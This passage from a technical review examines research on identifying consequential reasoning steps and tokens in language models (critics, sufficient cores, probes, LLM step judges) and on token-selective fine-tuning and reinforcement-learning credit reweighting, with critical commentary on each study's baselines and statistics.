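| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 2023 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

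Training helped the critics much more than size did, since the 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one. More than half of the steps the critics ranked highest were consequential in wrong responses, but fewer than half were in right responses. Responses by Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer (see the section on steps). A critic can easily recognise such a step by its wording, and because the critic is given the correct answer, it can also see that the stated answer is wrong. Du and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a right answer.

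Another result from Du and colleagues supports the first explanation. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and its rollouts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Writing one of them raises the chance of that answer from 10% to 100%, an advantage of 0.9, while the chance of the correct answer stays at zero. Measuring advantage against the correct answer therefore removes many of these easy cases. When advantage was measured this way, the critics' lead on wrong responses disappeared, and relative to chance they did at least as well on right ones. But the critics were less accurate overall, scoring between 0.028 and 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60. It would help to know how well a simple rule that flags only the step stating the answer would do.

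However well a judge reads the text, it would also need to know how the model that wrote the trace tends to behave, because advantage depends on the model as well as the text, as with "42" in the pens problem. The critics could learn some of this from their training data, which may be why training helped so much.

### The smallest set of steps that suffices

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead call a step important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. Deleting a single step, paraphrasing it or replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots rarely made a difference, because the rest of the trace could make up for the loss. They therefore looked for the core, the smallest set of steps that is still enough to reach the correct answer.

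A set of steps has to pass two tests. The first, sufficiency, forces an answer after those steps five times and requires at least four right answers. The second, attainability, requires the shortened text to be reasonably natural for the model. It uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model per token:

attainability = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(immediate answer) − PPL(full trace)]

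Here PPL is perplexity given the problem, and T is the set of steps. The result is 1 if the set is as predictable as the full trace and 0 if it is as surprising as the correct answer placed directly after the problem. The threshold was 0.8, and using 0.6 or 0.9 instead hardly changed the size of the core.

Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models on competition mathematics, using MATH-500 and a larger collection called HARP. They kept only problems that a model solved with a trace but usually failed without one. They also removed every step that stated the answer or was enough alone to produce it, which prevents the copying that affected several earlier pruning experiments. If the remaining steps were no longer enough to produce the answer, they dropped the trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HARP, this left 938 of 2,808 traces. They then cut each trace to the shortest opening stretch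 that passed both tests, on average between 34% and 64% of its steps.

They then searched for the core in two stages:

1. Select the steps that seem to influence the answer directly or through other steps, and discard the rest.
2. Rank the selected steps by importance and try to remove them one at a time, starting with the least important. Keep a removal only if the shortened set still passes both tests, and stop when no further step can go.

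One version of the search measured influence with gradients, which estimate how strongly each step affects the probabilities of later steps. Another asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to select and rank the steps from the text. A third skipped the first stage and tried removing steps in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the opening stretch, so lower is better.

| Model | HARP, random | HARP, Gemini | HARP, gradients | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, Gemini | MATH-500, gradients |
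|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

Gemini's cores were 5 to 12 points larger than those from random removal in all ten comparisons. Gradients gave cores 2 to 4 points smaller than random removal in nine comparisons and a larger one in the tenth, so the claim that gradients consistently give the smallest core isn't quite right.

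Because the random version skips the first stage, these differences don't measure the quality of the rankings alone. It starts with every step still available, and it tries many more removals. Each attempt is also another chance to pass by luck, because the sufficiency test uses only five samples. A set that really leads to the right answer 60% of the time passes with a probability of

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.34

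so some of the small random cores may not be sufficient at all. Testing the final sets again with new samples would show how many are.

Gemini may also have done worse because of the first stage, which instructed it to discard restatements. Suppose two steps derive an intermediate result and a third repeats it. Keeping only the repetition gives a core of one step, but if Gemini discards the repetition first, both derivation steps have to stay. The first stage can't be the whole explanation, since the gradient version also has a first stage and did well. Comparing the rankings themselves would require all three searches to start from the same steps and make the same number of attempts.

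This example also shows that a trace can have more than one core, so if a search finds one core, a step outside it may be as useful as a step inside it.

### Probes against a judge

Nikankin and colleagues then asked whether a model's internal states show which steps are important. They labeled steps using the gradient search, counting those in the final core as important and those discarded in the first stage as removable. They left out the steps removed in the second stage, often about half of all steps, because these fall between the two extremes.

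They ran each model on the problem and its trace, averaged the model's internal states over the tokens of each step, and trained a small neural network (a probe) on the averages to predict whether the step was important or removable. On equal numbers of each kind, the probes were right 80% to 84% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the full trace and asked to classify 1,500 steps per model and dataset, was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

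The labels come from gradients inside the model, and the probes read states inside the same model, so the comparison could be circular. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random search, which uses no internal measure. These probes were 80% to 83% accurate on HARP and 75% to 80% accurate on MATH-500, so they had learned more than the gradient ranking. But the team didn't test Gemini on the random-search labels, so we don't know how far apart Gemini and the probes would be on labels that don't favour internal measures.

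The comparison is also uneven because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini had no examples. ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the labels, was more accurate than Gemini but less accurate than the probes. Gemini also had to answer a somewhat different question, whether the later sentences would still have logical support without the step. A step can be logically necessary and still removable, because the model can work out the missing result again.

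The probes' accuracy may also be somewhat too high. Nikankin and colleagues split individual steps between training and test sets, apparently without keeping steps from the same trace together. If most of the labelled steps in one trace are removable, a probe can do well by recognising the trace. Testing on traces not used in training would rule this out.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states contain more information about importance than the text does. Strictly speaking, that can't be right, because the network computes those states from the text. The model's weights could add something, such as information about what is hard for that particular model. But when the researchers fed one model's traces to a different model and trained a probe on the second model's states, the probe was about as accurate. A different model could therefore get the information the probes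 used from the same text. The result shows that a trained classifier can extract this information from a language model's states, and that Gemini didn't extract it from the text when simply asked.

That makes the probes rather similar to the critics trained by Du and colleagues, and their much higher scores don't contradict the critics' low ones. Half of the steps in the probe experiment were important. If only 2% were, a probe that was right about 80% of both kinds of step would have a precision of

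0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.08

so about 92% of the steps it flagged would be false alarms. The targets differ too, since a step can belong to the core and have no advantage because the model would nearly always have written it.

Surface features of the text were a poor guide to the labels. Length, position, number of digits and the presence of stock phrases each correlated only weakly with the probes' predictions, and a classifier that combined such features was much less accurate than the probes. In traces by GPT-OSS-20B, "Let's analyze." was removable, while "Let's compute vectors." elsewhere was part of a core. The second phrase may have affected the model's answer, or it may have been kept only because of a few unlucky samples when its removal was tested.

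### Finding an error and finding a decisive step

Developers often use language models to grade the steps of a solution, usually by asking whether each step is correct. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests how well GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini do this. Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one middle step in each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps, and left the rest unchanged.

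Given a whole altered solution, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of cases but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. For o4-mini, which did best, the figures were 94% and 40%. If one solution in ten contained an error, only about a fifth of the solutions it flagged would be faulty:

0.1 × 0.94 / (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.40) ≈ 0.21

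Judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness about 3 out of 4 on average.

Finding every error would not show which ones changed the outcome. In these altered solutions, the planted error has no effect on the final answer because the later steps were already written and stay the same. In an ordinary trace, the model may correct an error a few lines later, so judging whether the error was harmful requires knowing how often that model recovers from it. A decisive step may also contain no error, as in the problem about the spectators, where the correct word for women led a model to reason incorrectly.

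How to grade a step depends on the purpose. A teacher who wants a valid proof should mark an error even if the final answer is still right. Someone who wants to know why a model reached its answer needs the step's advantage, which a judge's verdict on correctness can't replace. Training a grader on rollouts brings it closer to measuring advantage, but the critics that Du and colleagues trained this way still missed most of the consequential steps in correct responses.

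Such critics could still save compute by choosing which steps to test with rollouts, since confirming a flagged step takes rollouts only from just before and just after it. If 2% of steps are consequential, then based on the precision figures above, testing the 0.5% that a critic ranks highest would find about 14% of the consequential steps in wrong responses and about 3% in right ones.

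## Training on selected tokens

Another way to test a selection of tokens is to train a model on it. If the model learns as much from a tenth of the tokens as from all of them, that tenth contained most of what it could learn from those traces. Reinforcement learning on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy applies this idea, as does cDPO, which concentrates the penalty for a wrong solution on the tokens suspected of causing the error.

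A token that is useful for training is not necessarily one that decides a given answer. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate finished solutions, and selecting tokens changes only the loss that training reduces:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | prefix) / Σ mₜ

Here mₜ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. Unselected tokens stay in the text, so the model can still use a number such as "42" when the loss leaves it out. Training students on pruned traces tests something different, because the deleted tokens are missing from the text too. Conversely, training on the tokens around a final answer can raise test scores by teaching the model to state answers in the form the checker expects, even if those tokens don't influence which answer it reaches.

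### Shuffling outputs to find boilerplate

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, published an early and very direct test for filler. Their data came from tool use, where a model thinks about a request and then calls a piece of software. Boilerplate in such data includes labels such as "Action:" and connecting phrases such as "Based on the user's request". The test goes like this:

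1. Take 1% of the examples and shuffle the outputs, so that each request is followed by the response to a different one.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs.
3. For every token in the full data, compare the loss, −log p, under the copy and under the original model. If the copy's loss is no higher, the token counts as boilerplate. Otherwise it counts as reasoning.

The copy can learn that "Based on the user's request" is a common opening, which is true whatever the request, but it can't learn which tool suits which request because the pairs are wrong.

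Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models and gave more weight to whichever group of tokens had the higher loss at the time, usually the reasoning tokens. They compared this with a method that picks out the formatting tokens with hand-written patterns. The table gives the average score on four tool-use benchmarks.

| Division of tokens | Weights | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
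| None | Equal | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Hand-written patterns | Adaptive | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Shuffling | Fixed | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Shuffling | Adaptive | 59.3 | 60.0 |

With the same adaptive weights, dividing tokens by the shuffling test scored almost 10 points higher than dividing them by hand-written patterns, so the method of division made a large difference. But about half of the gain over equal weights for the first model, and two thirds for the second, came from one benchmark of nested tool calls, where their scores rose from 14.0 to 27.8 and from 19.5 to 32.0, respectively.

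The test would also be less suitable for mathematics. Shuffling breaks the link between a request and its output but leaves each output intact, so any token that follows from earlier text in the same output stays predictable. Ye and colleagues note that the tool name after "Action:" is copied from the preceding thought. In the pens trace, "37" follows from "42 − 5 =" whatever the question was, so the test might well label it boilerplate even though it is a calculated result.

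### Critical Token Fine-tuning

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, instead chose tokens by their effect on the answer. They had each of five models solve the GSM8K training problems, always writing its most probable token, and kept the correct solutions. At each position in these solutions, they substituted the model's second most probable token and let the model finish, then repeated this with the third. If both versions ended in a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. (Lin and colleagues used the same word for tokens that make a solution go wrong, but here it means tokens that correct solutions seem to need.) They then trained each model on the critical tokens in its own solutions.

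The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eleven mathematics benchmarks. The entropy and attention columns show results after training on the same number of tokens, chosen by high entropy or by how much attention they receive.

| Model | Tokens that were critical | Before training | All tokens | Entropy | Attention | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
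| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

Ruan and colleagues found that training on 7% to 12% of the tokens beat training on all of them by 0.5 to 6.4 points. They tried nine combinations of batch size and learning rate and reported the best one for each method, so the 0.5-point gain for Llama is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains for the Qwen2.5 models are much harder to attribute to chance.

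These gains may not come entirely from choosing the right tokens. Fine-tuning on every token makes a model more certain everywhere, including at positions where several wordings would do. Training on a few tokens preserves most of this variety, and models trained this way started later reinforcement learning with higher entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, choosing tokens by entropy and choosing them by attention both gained 2.6 points over training on all tokens, and their scores differed by at most 0.3 points on each of the eleven benchmarks. Since such different rules gave nearly the same results, part of the gain may come from training on fewer tokens. Training on a random 8% of tokens would measure that part, but Ruan and colleagues did not include this comparison.

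Some of the improvement may also come from a change in the form of the answers. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on a set of college mathematics problems, where accuracy was 30.1% after training on critical tokens and 15.4% after training on all tokens. The training problems were all at grade-school level and the model had already solved every one, so it can't have learned college mathematics from them.

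Numbers make up over 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, over 70% for OLMo2-7B and over 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. This would be expected from a substitution test, because replacing a word often gives a paraphrase, while replacing a number usually gives an error. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on all the numbers in its solutions, without any substitution test, its accuracy was between the results for training on all tokens and on critical tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on numbers alone gave much worse results than either.

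These tokens also differ from tokens with a large advantage. Qwen2.5-7B gave its critical tokens an average probability of 90.5%, compared with 90.4% for its other tokens. Since the size of a token's advantage can't exceed 1 minus its probability, the critical tokens changed the chance of a right answer by at most 9.5 percentage points on average. A token is critical under the substitution test if another token in its place would have led to a wrong answer, even if the model was very unlikely to write that other token. By this test, "42" in the pens problem is probably critical, despite its negligible advantage.

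### Why credit cancels under GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning uses only correct solutions, while GRPO also learns from wrong ones. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) argues that learning from both correct and wrong solutions already selects tokens, even though GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit.

Suppose a weak model answers the pens problem twice. One response begins "Okay, 3 × 14 = 42" and ends in 37, and the other begins "Okay, 3 × 14 = 52" and ends in 47. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and every token gets a credit of +1 in the first response and −1 in the second. Suppose also that the model opens with "Okay" a third of the time and writes "42" half the time and "52" the other half.

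As explained in the section on uncertainty, writing a token with probability p pushes its score up by 1 − p times the credit. It also pushes the score of each alternative down by that alternative's probability times the credit. This gives:

| Token | Push from the right response | Push from the wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | +0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| "42" | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
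| "52" | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The two pushes on "Okay" cancel because the token and its prefix are the same in both responses. At the number, the pushes add together because penalising "52" also makes "42" more likely. Training on the correct response alone would give "Okay" a push of 0.67 and "42" only 0.50, reinforcing the filler more than the calculation.

Tokens can also affect each other from different places in the text. Cheng and colleagues approximate the change in a token's log-probability after one update as

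Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η / N) Σ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, Aₖ is the credit of the response that contains token k, and gₖ is the gradient of that token's log-probability. The sum includes token j itself, but it also includes every other token. Looking only at the network's last layer, they find that two different tokens usually have little effect on each other, except where they compete for the same place, as "42" and "52" do. For two occurrences of the same token, the effect is

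⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ≈ ⟨hⱼ, hₖ⟩ (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ)

where hⱼ and hₖ are the model's final internal states just before it writes each one. If both occurrences have a probability of 50%, the last two factors multiply to 0.25. If both have 99%, the product is 0.0001. The effect is therefore strongest between uncertain occurrences of the same word in similar contexts.

Suppose "So" occurs once in the right response and three times in the wrong one, in contexts similar enough to give equal gradients. Their signed sum is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, which makes "So" less likely even in the right response.

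To test this, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update. When they removed uncertain occurrences of the token they were tracking, that token ended up less likely in about 75% of cases. When they removed random tokens, this happened in about 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

### Tokens that move against their reward

Cheng and colleagues also measured the probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens changed in the opposite direction to their response's reward, becoming less likely in correct responses or more likely in incorrect ones. The shares of tokens that became more likely and less likely were almost the same in correct and incorrect responses. This pattern largely disappeared when the model trained only on correct responses.

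When a response succeeds, all its tokens receive equal credit, but the measurements show that the tokens' probabilities don't change equally. Mishra and colleagues' statement that every token is reinforced equally, including irrelevant preamble and filler, is therefore true only of the credit.

The figure of nearly half includes very small changes, because Cheng and colleagues counted any change in log-probability above 10⁻⁶, or about one part in a million of the token's probability. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, after the early rapid gains, more than 99% of tokens change in probability by less than 0.06 per update, and the larger changes fall mainly on high-entropy tokens.

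To see which tokens benefit from the cancellation, Cheng and colleagues made two separate updates from the same saved model and batch of responses, one using only the correct responses and the other using both correct and incorrect ones. The first update mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens. The second shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions, which they describe as reasoning tokens. Because the model and batch were the same, the shift must come from including the incorrect responses. But the categories are based on parts of speech, so they don't show whether any of these words affected an answer.

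Cheng and colleagues therefore also estimated values with 256 rollouts from just before and just after sampled tokens. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher values than tokens it had made less likely, in both right and wrong responses. This agrees with the earlier point that uniform credit, averaged over enough responses, pushes in the same direction as each token's own advantage would. But the difference is small, probably a few tenths of a percentage point on average, since they plot it in thousandths. Each update therefore seems to favour useful tokens slightly, which can add up over many updates, but this isn't a reliable way to identify decisive tokens.

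If cancellation helps training, then training should improve when all responses to a problem are kept in the same update. Standard software often spreads them over several updates. Keeping them together raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8 to 42.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9 to 33.7 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1 to 50.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Part of the first gain came from stability, because ordinary training of that model collapsed. Balancing the number of right and wrong responses as well raised the averages to 45.0, 36.1 and 50.8, but this involves collecting more responses and discarding some, so it also changes which responses the model learns from.

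### Reweighting by a token's effect on the answer

Other researchers explicitly assign different credit to different tokens. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replace each token with a padding token and score it by the KL divergence I between the model's answer probabilities before and after. The replacement can't change the probability of the correct answer by more than √(I / 2), so a score of 0.02 rules out a change of more than 10 percentage points.

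A version that needs less compute adds a little noise to the vectors for all the tokens at once and uses one backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token. The method then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response. With a threshold of 0.4, a token with a score of 0.2 gets half the usual weight, and a token with a score of 1 gets three times the usual weight. Finally, the method rescales the weights so that they average 1.

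Li, Kang and colleagues included random weights as a control, which Ruan and colleagues did not. The table gives average scores in percent. The averages for the two larger models include the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
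| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| Gradient score | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| Padding score | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights gave about the same results as equal weights, so uneven credit doesn't help by itself. Using the scores beat using entropy by 0.8 to 1.6 points when the scores were computed with padding, and by 0.3 to 1.3 points when they were computed with gradients. An update took 4.2 times as long per token with padding and 1.4 times as long with gradients.

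The random-weight control could be closer to the method, because its weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas the method concentrates credit on fewer tokens. Shuffling the method's own weights among the tokens of each response would preserve that concentration. The difference in concentration could matter, because the results depend heavily on the weighting rule. With the gradient score and a threshold of 0.3, Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. With a threshold of 0.7, it reached only 74.2%. When the method only boosted tokens, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 61.3%.

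Li, Kang and colleagues also checked whether their scores identify the same tokens as a substitution test. They took 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each token in turn with the model's second choice, much as Ruan and colleagues had done. They counted a token as causal if continuing from the replacement changed whether the answer was right. They then ranked all tokens by score and measured how many of the causal ones were near the top. At every cutoff, both scores recovered substantially more causal tokens than entropy did, and the padding score recovered the most.

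Ranking tokens by entropy is a weak baseline here. It should do little better than chance, because Ruan and colleagues found that critical tokens have about the same entropy as others (0.20 and 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B). Ranking all number tokens first would be a stronger baseline, since most of the critical tokens they found were numbers.

The agreement is still informative because the two tests work differently. In the substitution test, the model rewrites everything after the substituted token. The padding test keeps the later text, so it should miss tokens whose effects are already in that text.

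### Reweighting by sensitivity to praise and blame

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation. It scores each token in a finished response by how much the token's log-probability changes when a prompt is added, not by the token's effect on the answer. The change is computed separately for two prompts, one saying that the solution is correct and brilliant and the other saying that it is wrong and terrible. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two changes, ignoring the sign.

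One might expect praise to raise the probability of good steps and blame to lower it. In 400 responses, however, 82% to 85% of tokens hardly reacted to either prompt. Of the 8% to 10% that reacted to both, more than nine in ten moved in the same direction both times. The most sensitive tokens were words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators barely reacted. He and colleagues conclude that the score mainly identifies words that are easy to replace, and so they give those words less credit:

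w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05)))

for tokens with s of at least 0.05, and w = 1 for the rest. A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The method then rescales the weights to an average of 1, as Li, Kang and colleagues do.

On five sets of competition problems, this raised average accuracy over GRPO by 4.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues list larger gains, but those are measured against the model before training. The gains over GRPO are big for such a small adjustment. At most 18% of tokens lose up to a fifth of their credit, and the others gain less than 4%. Qwen3-1.7B's responses also grew to about 11,500 tokens, compared with at most 10,000 under GRPO, which may explain some of its improvement.

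Giving sensitive tokens up to 20% more credit also improved on GRPO, though by a smaller margin than giving them 20% less. If opposite weightings both help, the gain from either one can't show that sensitive tokens deserve less credit. Repeating the runs and testing a version that assigns the same weights to random tokens would show how much of the gain depends on choosing these tokens.

### When different selections all help

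Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy favours words such as "wait" and "thus", including many that He and colleagues give less credit. Both methods beat ordinary training on some models. Critical Token Fine-tuning favours numbers, which often have low entropy. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) weight tokens by whether the update at each position also raises the score from a separate reward model. They report better results than GRPO in all four settings they tried. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) proposes choosing tokens by how surprising each one is relative to the other options at its position.

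These methods may improve training in different ways, so they can all help even if they select different tokens. One may reduce noise in the updates, another may preserve variety in the model's wording, and a third may strengthen its arithmetic. Beating training on all tokens is therefore weak evidence that a method has selected the tokens that matter. A random selection of the same size is a better baseline, but few of these studies include one. The runs being compared also have to match in other respects, such as training data and test sets. Li, Wu and colleagues included a random fifth of the tokens as a baseline, but their first set of runs used only 40% of the training data and parts of the test sets, and they caution against comparing those scores with their later ones.

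A failed selection is just as hard to interpret. When He and colleagues cut the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 50% or 100%, training collapsed, although these were the words that seemed easiest to replace. A network uses the same weights at every position, so updates made for other tokens still affect how it predicts a token left out of the loss. The model may have needed regular training on the sensitive tokens to keep writing coherently, even if choosing "So" over "Therefore" never changed an answer.

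Training results are averages over thousands of responses, so even if training on "Wait" helps on average, the "Wait" in a particular trace might not have changed the answer.
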